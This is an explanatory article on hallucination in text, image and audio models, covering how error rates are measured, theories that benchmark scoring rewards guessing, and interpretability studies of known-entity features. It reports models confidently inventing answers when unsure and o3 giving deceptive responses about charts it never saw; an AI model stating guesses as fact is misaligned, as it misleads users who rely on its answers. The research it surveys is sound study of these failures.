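# Hallucination in Text, Image and Audio Models, and How Far Retrieval Corrects It

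## What is a hallucination, and how is it measured?

A hallucination is output that a generative AI model presents as fact, or as a description of its input, but that is false or is supported by neither the input nor a reliable source. The term applies across media. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong titles for the PhD dissertation of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, and three different wrong dates for his birthday. Models that take images can fail in the same way. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), testers gave the company's models questions about scientific charts with the charts removed. They classed 87% of the responses from o3, a model released earlier that year, as deceptive. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper can transcribe a silent stretch of a recording as "Thanks for watching". A video of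 Scotland's Glenfinnan Viaduct from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, shows a second railway track that does not exist and a steam engine with an extra chimney.

### How a model produces words and pictures

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, often 100,000 or more. Given the text so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

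$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Low values of the temperature setting $T$ concentrate the probability on the top-scoring token, and high values spread it out. The program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end.

Almost any month is a fluent continuation of "Adam Kalai was born on". If the model learned the right date well during training, that date gets most of the probability. Otherwise the probability is spread over many dates, and sampling still produces one, quite possibly a different one each time, phrased as confidently as a correct answer. "I don't know" is just another possible continuation with its own probability, and no step in generation checks the finished sentence against the facts.

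Models that take images or sound add an encoder before this loop. An image encoder cuts the picture into small squares, say 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar items lie close together. A picture 224 pixels on a side gives 196 squares. For a recording, the software first measures how much energy the sound has at each pitch in slices of a few hundredths of a second, then encodes the slices in a similar way. In many designs these embeddings take the place of word tokens in the input; in others the model receives them through a separate channel at each step. Both designs still produce the description or transcript token by token.

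A diffusion model, a common kind of image generator, learns to predict the random noise that its developers have added to training images, so that a program can subtract it. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by an encoding of the user's request, until an image remains.

### False to the world, or false to the source

A factual error contradicts real-world facts, while an unfaithful output contradicts the document, image or recording that the model received, or adds information that isn't in it. One sentence can do both. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that says the FDA, the US drug regulator, rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article says the FDA approved it in 2019.

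An answer can also be factually correct but unfaithful to its source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers "Paris".

The reverse case, in which the source supports a false answer, matters more for retrieval, where a system fetches documents and the model answers from them. Suppose the system holds an encyclopaedia page last edited in 2023, and someone asks today where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The page supports the answer "Tokyo", which is false because Paris hosted the Games in 2024. A newer page would correct that error, but it would not stop a model from giving answers that contradict the page.

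### The dispute over the word

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where researchers used it for translations unrelated to the input sentence. In summarisation research, it came to mean any passage that the source document did not support, even if it was true. As models became more capable, the word spread to false statements in general, which is now its everyday meaning. OpenAI, for example, defines hallucinations as "instances where a model confidently generates an answer that isn't true".

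Bang and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly, as output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. The answer is wrong, they argue, but it isn't a hallucination, because it agrees with what the model learned. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition. It excludes errors from stale training data, retrieval errors (the system fetched an irrelevant document) and reasoning errors such as 1+1=3, on the ground that these involve different abilities and need separate tests.

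The narrow definition is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. HalluLens addresses this by building questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that most leading models have trained on it. Fan and colleagues object that a statement that contradicts Wikipedia may still come from another page in the training data. They instead require a citation for each factual claim and check the citation. This is practical, but it also penalizes a model that gets a fact right and cites a source that doesn't exist.

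Liu and colleagues would rather make the standard explicit and let it vary. An evaluator fixes a reference world $W$, which may be a document, a database or the real world, along with the part of it that the model can see and a policy $P$ for conflicts between sources. A function $T_{W,P}$ then labels each claim $c$ in the output $y$ as true, false or unknown, given the input $x$. With $C(y)$ for the set of claims in the output, $y$ is a hallucination if

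$$\exists\, c \in C(y) : \; T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

Suppose a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if judged against the passage, but correct if judged against the real world. The scheme does miss some inventions. For example, it labels a made-up population for an imaginary country "unknown", whereas the older summarisation research would have counted it as a hallucination.

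Other work uses the term much more broadly. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, apply the scheme to chess, simple grid-based game worlds and computer terminals, where hallucination includes relying on an outdated value and miscalculating the effect of a move. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, includes even true statements that a model reaches through flawed reasoning.

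The definition determines which corrections count as retrieval reducing hallucination. Under the narrow definition, retrieval that replaces "Tokyo" with "Paris" removes no hallucination. That may suit an engineer looking for the faulty component, but the broad definition is more useful to a person who needs the right answer.

Some would drop the word "hallucination". In people, it means a false perception, which is an odd way to describe the errors of a text model that perceives nothing. The computer scientist Mary Shaw has also objected that the term makes plain errors sound like the quirks of a mind. "Confabulation" suits the three dissertation titles better, though it also comes from psychology. Clinicians use it to describe people filling gaps in memory with invented material, without intending to deceive.

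### Why published rates do not compare

A hallucination rate is a fraction, and evaluators use different denominators. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the other 20.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, getting 60 right and 20 wrong and abstaining on 20. Dividing the wrong answers by all questions gives 20/100, or 20%. OpenAI reports this measure for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides the wrong answers by all the questions the model did not answer correctly, which gives 20/40, or 50%. This measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. The formula is $i/(p+i+a)$, where $i$ counts incorrect answers, $p$ partially correct ones and $a$ abstentions. *KGHaluBench* (2026) leaves abstentions out of the denominator, which gives 20/80, or 25%.

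The first two measures can rank models in opposite orders. A model with 90 right answers, 9 wrong and 1 declined scores 9% on the first measure and 90% on the second. Compared with a model that scores 20% and 50%, it does much better on the first and much worse on the second. OpenAI's SimpleQA results for two small models from 2025 show how much declining to answer affects the scores. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The two are about equally accurate, but o4-mini scores 75% on the first measure and 99% on the second, while gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 26% and 33%.

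Neither measure suits a long answer, which may contain dozens of statements, some true and some false. For long answers, evaluators usually divide the number of unsupported claims by the number of claims they could check, as Fan and colleagues do. Others count the responses that contain errors. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect and 22.0% of its responses had at least one major error. For gpt-5-thinking, the two figures were close, at 4.5% and 4.8%.

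Faithfulness tests add one more kind of number. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gives a rate of 1.4% from Vectara, a company that tests how often models add unsupported material when they summarise a document. Versions of GPT-5, all from 2025, therefore carry rates from about 1% to about 80%:

| Test | What the rate divides | GPT-5's rate |
|---|---|---|
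| Vectara's summaries (TechRadar) | Summaries with unsupported content, by all summaries | 1.4% |
| ChatGPT prompts, browsing on (OpenAI) | Incorrect claims, by all claims | 4.5% |
| SimpleQA, no web access (OpenAI) | Wrong answers, by all questions | 40% |
| AA-Omniscience, no tools (Jackson and colleagues) | Wrong answers, by questions not answered correctly | 81% |

Different denominators explain only part of the spread. The questions also differ in difficulty, and in two of the four tests the model had to answer from its weights alone.

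Even one company's figure for one model can change within a day. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 with a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the page to show that the figure dropped to 2% that afternoon and was back at 4.2% a day later. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version, settings and run. That is plausible, but a few points is about as large as the rates themselves. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that the model's technical documentation does not give the number of test items. If there were 500, the difference between 2% and 4.2% would be 11 answers.

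### Checking a long answer claim by claim

To score a long answer, evaluators have a language model split it into atomic claims, each carrying one piece of information. Liu and colleagues give the example of an invented news article in which TechCorp reports revenue of $2.1 billion and misses analysts' expectations. In the summary, TechCorp exceeds expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion, and its chief executive praises the strong performance. Only the revenue figure is true, so the hallucination rate is 67% when measured by claims, because two of the three are false, and 100% when measured by responses, because the only response contains a false claim.

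When there is no source article, the checker has to find evidence. For each claim, a widely used program called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) has a model write a search query and collects snippets from Google. It repeats this for up to five steps, then the model decides whether the results support the claim. Fan and colleagues point out that the model sees only snippets, not full pages. It can therefore mark a true claim as unsupported when the evidence is in a table or footnote outside the snippet, or accept a false claim when the snippet is ambiguous.

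Their own checker fetches full texts, including PDFs. A planning model searches for up to five rounds, stopping early if it has enough evidence, and a filter then keeps about 1,500 words of the most relevant passages. The judge checks whether each cited work exists as described and whether it supports what the tested model attributes to it. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. For instance, one model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but said its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA only allows questions whose answers do not change over time, and finding the error requires reading the paper.

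Such judges appear to split responses into claims reliably. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found one that misstated the original response, 13 that made no sense out of context, and three omissions.

The verdicts are less reliable. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates annotate more than 120 claims from ten responses, which took about ten hours. The two agreed 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the content. The full-text checker matched their consensus on 87.9% of claims, and SAFE matched it on 81.8%. OpenAI's grader for ChatGPT prompts, which also has web access, agreed with human raters only 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that its grader tended to catch more real errors than the raters did.

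A larger audit suggests that the mistakes lean towards rejecting true claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) examined VeriScore, a checker that compares each claim with ten web search results. Two members of the team labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, while the two people matched each other on only 78%, so human judgement is itself an unreliable standard here. Where both people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If the search finds nothing about a true claim, the claim gets the same label as a false one, so a hallucination rate based on such labels will tend to be too high.

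The score also depends on the evidence used to check the claims. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the open web, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty points for the models that wrote at length, and the models' ranking changed. Brevity also distorts the score. One model in their comparison had the highest share of supported claims on biographies because it wrote only a single sentence.

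## Why does training lead a language model to guess?

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, producing a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for good answers. Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang argued in an OpenAI preprint of September 2025 that both stages encourage guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that pretraining makes errors about obscure facts almost unavoidable, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Post-training could replace those errors with "I don't know", but most of the tests that developers use to compare models give no credit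 for that answer.

### From judging statements to making them

The proof starts from the fact that judging whether a statement is valid is easier than writing a valid one. A model that wrote only valid statements, and covered the range of its training text, could also judge validity, because it would assign valid statements a high probability and invalid ones almost none. So if nothing in the data distinguishes true statements of some kind from false ones, a base model that fits the data well will produce false ones.

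Let $\mathcal{X}$ be a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. The training text follows a probability distribution $p$ that gives errors zero probability. The base model is another distribution, $\hat p$, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors, $\mathrm{err}=\hat p(\mathcal{E})$.

Now imagine a quiz, "Is it valid?" (IIV). Half the items come from $p$, and the other half are errors picked at random with equal chances. The base model takes the quiz by a fixed rule: item $x$ counts as valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the share of the quiz that this rule gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that

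$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid texts, so the fraction is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the threshold $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and their total probability in the training text.

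The inequality comes from adding the two kinds of mistake the rule can make. First, it can accept errors. Each error makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the quiz, but the model generates each accepted one with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, more than twice as much. Second, the rule can reject valid texts. Suppose the valid texts below the threshold make up a share $q$ of the training text, and so $q/2$ of the quiz. The model must then place at least $q-\delta$ of its own probability below the threshold. At most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that can fall on valid texts, because each gets $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ or less, and the rest falls on errors.

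The same result holds for answers to questions, with the valid and wrong answers counted per question. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the fraction is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the training text always gives the date, three extreme models come out as follows:

| Base model | $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ | $\delta$ | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
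|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all 365 dates equal probability | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always gives the right date | 0% | 0 | None | 0% |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | None | 0% |

The model that always abstains does no better on the quiz than the one that guesses at random. The bound does not constrain it because it is badly calibrated, producing "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in the training text.

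### Facts that appear only once

Real base models know some birthdays and not others. Their error rate depends on how many of the birthdays that could come up are missing from the training data, and this can be estimated from the data itself by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Call a question a singleton if its answer appears exactly once in the training data, leaving aside any "I don't know". With $N$ training examples and a set $\mathcal{S}$ of singletons, the singleton rate is

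$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{N}$$

A toy training set might contain ten birthday statements: five about Albert Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two private citizens. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. Half of the people appear only once, but the rate is a share of statements, not people. If one statement is removed at random, the other nine lack its fact only if it was a singleton, which happens 20% of the time. So about one in five further statements from the same source should concern someone not in the training set.

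For somebody new, the data favour no date over any other, and 364 of the 365 possible guesses are wrong. A calibrated base model produces such guesses about as often as the source produces such statements, which puts its error rate near 20% × 364/365. The full theorem adds allowances for chance and miscalibration. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

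where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which for birthdays is 364. Suppose the training data hold 100 million birthday statements and 20 million of them are singletons. The bound is then 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%, less whatever $\delta$ is. With only 10,000 statements the last term alone is 90%, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is at most $\mathrm{sr} \times 364/365$ plus $13/\sqrt{N}$, so for large datasets nobody could prove a much higher floor.

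The errors in the theorem concern people who are missing from the training data, and the theorem uses the singletons only to estimate how much is missing. It does not imply that models get the singletons themselves wrong, and a model may well remember the one obituary it trained on.

The core of this result comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which derived a similar bound for a model that generates text without a prompt and never abstains. Its example is a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. If half of all such posts occur once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the ones it writes. The later work extends the analysis to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know", and adds the link to classification.

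### What the bound leaves out

The theorem concerns base models, but real base models don't meet several of its conditions. Their training text contains falsehoods, people word the same fact in many ways, and users ask questions unlike those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect these differences to raise error rates, so they treat their figure as a lower bound.

The argument depends most on $\delta$ being small, and there is good reason to expect that it is. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over the training text. If a model gave the texts above the threshold too much probability in total, scaling those probabilities down slightly would lower the loss, so training could still improve the model. The available measurements are consistent with this. OpenAI's preprint reproduces charts for GPT-4, a model from 2023, which was well calibrated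 on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This evidence is limited, because choosing among four letters is much simpler than generating facts.

The singleton bound also requires facts with no learnable pattern. It does not apply to spelling or arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule, and it is close to zero for the capitals of countries, which appear often in training text. The singleton rate should be low for book and article titles too, because authors advertise their publications and most titles appear repeatedly, yet models often make titles up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is worse than a database at storing titles. That is compatible with the theorem, but the theorem does not explain this well-known kind of hallucination.

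It also doesn't cover unfaithful output. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, since a program could compare the answer with the document and filter out the mistakes.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the share of facts that appear only once in the training data affects hallucination, using models small enough to control. They first trained bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it, on 10,000 film records that listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. By changing how often records repeated, they raised the share of facts that appear once from 0% to 100%, and the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate rose more slowly than that share because miscalibration rose too. The exact coefficients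 of the effect varied between kinds of model, so Miao and Kearns claim only its direction.

They also tried to lower hallucination by deliberately making calibration worse. They fine-tuned T5-Small, a language model from 2019, on invented biographies, and for the last third of training repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Hallucinations fell by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy on direct questions barely changed, whereas without the repetition it would have kept improving slowly. This fits the theory, but the method isn't reliable. In two GPT-2 models, repetition late in training increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8–10%.

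### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove a much broader result, which holds for any training data. They number the models 0, 1, 2 and so on, in a list that a computer could generate and that covers every model of the kind in use today, at every stage of training. They number all possible questions in the same way. Then they define the correct answers so that the answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. In a stronger version, the correct answer to question $i$ differs from the answers of all models from 0 to $i$. Each model is then wrong on infinitely many questions. Model 7, for example, is wrong on question 7 and every question after it.

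The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the definitions. Each question has exactly one correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else. A model counts as hallucinating if it gets even one question wrong, however long or strange the question. Unlike facts about birthdays and court cases, the correct outputs in the proof are constructed to make the models on the list fail.

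Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it matters in practice. Suppose that one question accounts for half of all use, a second for a quarter, a third for an eighth, and so on without end. A model that answers only the first 20 correctly gets infinitely many questions wrong, but users would see an error less than once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can bring the probability of an error as close to zero as desired, whatever the correct answers are.

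Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program that memorises every answer in its training data and returns an empty reply to everything else. The data it needs grow exponentially with the length of the questions, and they show that no method could do much better under assumptions this weak. The result therefore refutes an argument from logic, but it gives no reason to think that a developer could collect enough data. They also leave the Kalai–Vempala problem of facts missing from the data outside their scope.

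OpenAI's simpler reply is that a system never hallucinates if it answers only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system could give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, it hallucinates almost constantly, because declining to answer counts as an error. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether declining should count as one. For a person who needs to trust the answers, it is plainly different from giving a false answer.

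Theorists have continued to publish pessimistic results, including *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) and *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026). Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating just by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. If all the training data are true, every false statement is outside them, so a model can hallucinate only by innovating. They prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone will not fix this.

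This refines the original result by showing that bad calibration helps only if it keeps the model to what it has learned. However, the proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for sums, because a model that has learned to add can produce endless new statements that are correct. Also, a model that answers "I don't know" isn't producing a new statement, because that phrase is in its training data.

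### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training ought to teach models to abstain rather than guess, but it often doesn't, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are scored. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability $c$ of being right, answering earns $c$ points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so always answering maximizes its score. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

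The remedy is an old one from school examinations, a penalty for errors. Choose a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer, with 0 for abstaining. The expected score for answering is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $c > t$. The table gives the expected score at several thresholds:

| Chance of being right | No penalty ($t=0$) | Penalty 1 ($t=0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t=0.75$) | Penalty 9 ($t=0.9$) |
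|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. Otherwise, a model can't tell whether a wrong guess would be harmless, as in a quiz, or dangerous, as in a question about the load limit of a lift. They want this change made to the main tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when the popular leaderboards all reward guessing. Of ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

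A rerun of SimpleQA shows how scoring affects guessing. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while its more cautious successor, GPT-5-mini, got 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. If a correct answer earned one point and an error lost one, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2. When the question included a note that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Guessing gave it about 6 more correct answers per hundred questions and 56 more errors.

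A second experiment used four larger models and a simple way to make them abstain. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood, and otherwise the system abstained. The scores that Kalai and colleagues report imply these approximate shares of the 4,326 questions, before and after the check:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
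|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

With the check, every model gave fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. At each stated penalty (1, 3 or 9 points), the check improved every model's score. Without it, all four models scored below zero at the two higher penalties, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Telling a model the penalty is evidently not enough to make it abstain as often as it should.

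Scoring that penalizes abstention undoubtedly rewards guessing. It is less certain that leaderboards are what keeps models guessing, because this experiment changed prompts and scoring but didn't train any models. GPT-5-mini also fits the argument poorly, since OpenAI released it even though it declines most SimpleQA questions and leaderboards still scored it lower for doing so. Developers can evidently train models to abstain when they choose to, even if this lowers headline accuracy.

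In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to state their confidence in each answer, rewarding both correctness and confidence that matched the outcome. This improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse. Their method scores stated confidence rather than abstention, so the results do not show how many answers a model would withhold if trained with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$.

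Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess. According to OpenAI's preprint, a model with a search engine is still rewarded for guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

The example answers used in post-training may also teach guessing. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer factual questions from its weights alone. They first checked which answers the model already knew, then varied the share of training examples whose answers were new to it. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than it learned to reproduce the familiar ones. As it learned the new facts, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including some whose answers it had known before. Such fine-tuning can therefore lower the hallucination rate at first and raise it later,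 as OpenAI's preprint summarises the result. Stopping the fine-tuning early avoids most of the added errors.

A plausible explanation is that training on an example with an unfamiliar answer teaches the model to state something without support, and that this habit spreads. Kang and colleagues found evidence consistent with this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). When asked about something it did not know, a model tended to reply as it had learned to reply to unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned to give specific answers to those questions made up a specific answer, while one fine-tuned to say "I don't know" tended to say that instead.

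A related effect appears in pretraining. In 2025 work cited by Miao and Kearns, Zucchet and colleagues trained models to recall synthetic facts. Accuracy stalled for long stretches, and errors jumped when the researchers added new facts. The stalls were shorter when a few facts appeared very often and most appeared rarely.

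## Can a model tell when it does not know a fact?

A developer can train a model to say "I don't know" in the right places only if the model's internal state differs between facts it has learned and facts it hasn't. Researchers have found such a difference for the names of people, places, films and songs, and have shown that it influences whether the model answers. But this difference reflects whether the name is familiar, and a model can recognise a name without having learned the fact the user wants.

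### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token. Single numbers in the list rarely mean anything by themselves. To make sense of them, researchers train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to approximate the list $x$ as a sum of recurring patterns:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

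Each $d_j$ is a feature, a fixed list of numbers that stands for one pattern, and $a_j(x)$ measures how active the feature is on the current token. The constant $b$ is the same for every token. Training penalises each $a_j$ that isn't zero, so only a few of the many thousands of features are active at once, and people can often work out what those few respond to. In experiments called steering, researchers add a multiple of $d_j$ to $x$ while the model is running, and the later layers behave as if that feature were strongly active.

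In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the model for facts about each one. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. For each feature, they took the share of known names on which it was active and subtracted the same share for unknown names. They then looked for features that separated the two groups in all four categories.

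The features that best distinguished known names from unknown ones were in the middle layers. One feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men". Another is active on the misspelt "Michael Joordan", the made-up film "20 Angry Men" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". In a check on 283 titles of songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, the features for unknown names were active more often, as expected.

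Steering showed that the features affect the model's behaviour. The team asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown names. Without steering, it declined some and made up answers to others. When they steered with the unknown-name feature, it declined almost all of them. The same feature made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

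The push was about twice the size of $x$ itself, so these results show what the feature can do but are weaker evidence of how much it does in ordinary use. A second experiment gives better evidence of that. The team edited the weights so that no part of the model could write the unknown-name feature into $x$, and refusals fell sharply. They had found the feature in the base model, before any training to decline questions, so post-training seems to have used a distinction that the model had already learned in pretraining.

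The same features influence recall. Early layers of Gemma 2 combine the information from a name's tokens at its last token. Later, attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens, extract a fact about the name and move it to the position where the answer begins. These heads attend more to familiar names. Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to the name, even when it was famous, and steering with the known-name feature increased it. An unfamiliar name therefore appears both to make the model more likely to refuse and to weaken its recall of facts about the name.

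Asking the model directly whether it knows a name is less informative. When prompted with "Are you sure you know" followed by the name, and told to answer yes or no, the model leaned towards yes even for names it did not know. Steering shifted the answer only slightly in the expected direction.

### How a half-familiar name leads to a guess

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. A group of features that makes the model refuse to answer is active by default, and features for familiar names suppress it. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't know. When the researchers activated the features that signal a known answer, the model said that Batkin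 plays chess.

A model can give a wrong answer instead of refusing when it recognises a person's name but knows little else about them. The researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, or to say "I don't know" if it wasn't sure. It named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Their explanation is that the model recognised Karpathy's name, which suppressed the default refusal, although it could not recall any of his papers. This is plausible, but it rests on a few traced examples, and the researchers say their tracing method satisfactorily explains only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

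Under the sorting rule that Ferrando and colleagues used, a player counts as known if the model gets his birthplace and team right, even if it can't give his date of birth. This failure is hard to avoid because a signal attached to the player's name is the same whether the question is about his team or his date of birth.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to the models of late 2026. Ferrando and colleagues repeated their main results on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, so the features are not unique to one company's training. But steering already had weaker effects in that model and in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 than in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

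### Predicting errors before they happen

A signal that depends on the whole question rather than just the name would be more useful. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in an earlier Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters. They excluded questions the model declined to answer, then compared its internal activity just before right and wrong answers. The feature that best distinguished the two responds to missing information in general. In ordinary text, for example, it is active on sentences reporting that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

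The feature scored 73.2 as a predictor of errors, where chance is 50 and perfection is 100. Given a random wrong answer and a random right one, the feature is more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time. A system that relied on it to filter answers would withhold many correct ones and let many errors through. The team chose the feature because it worked across films, cities and songs. They had to leave out basketball players because the model declined to answer nearly all questions about them.

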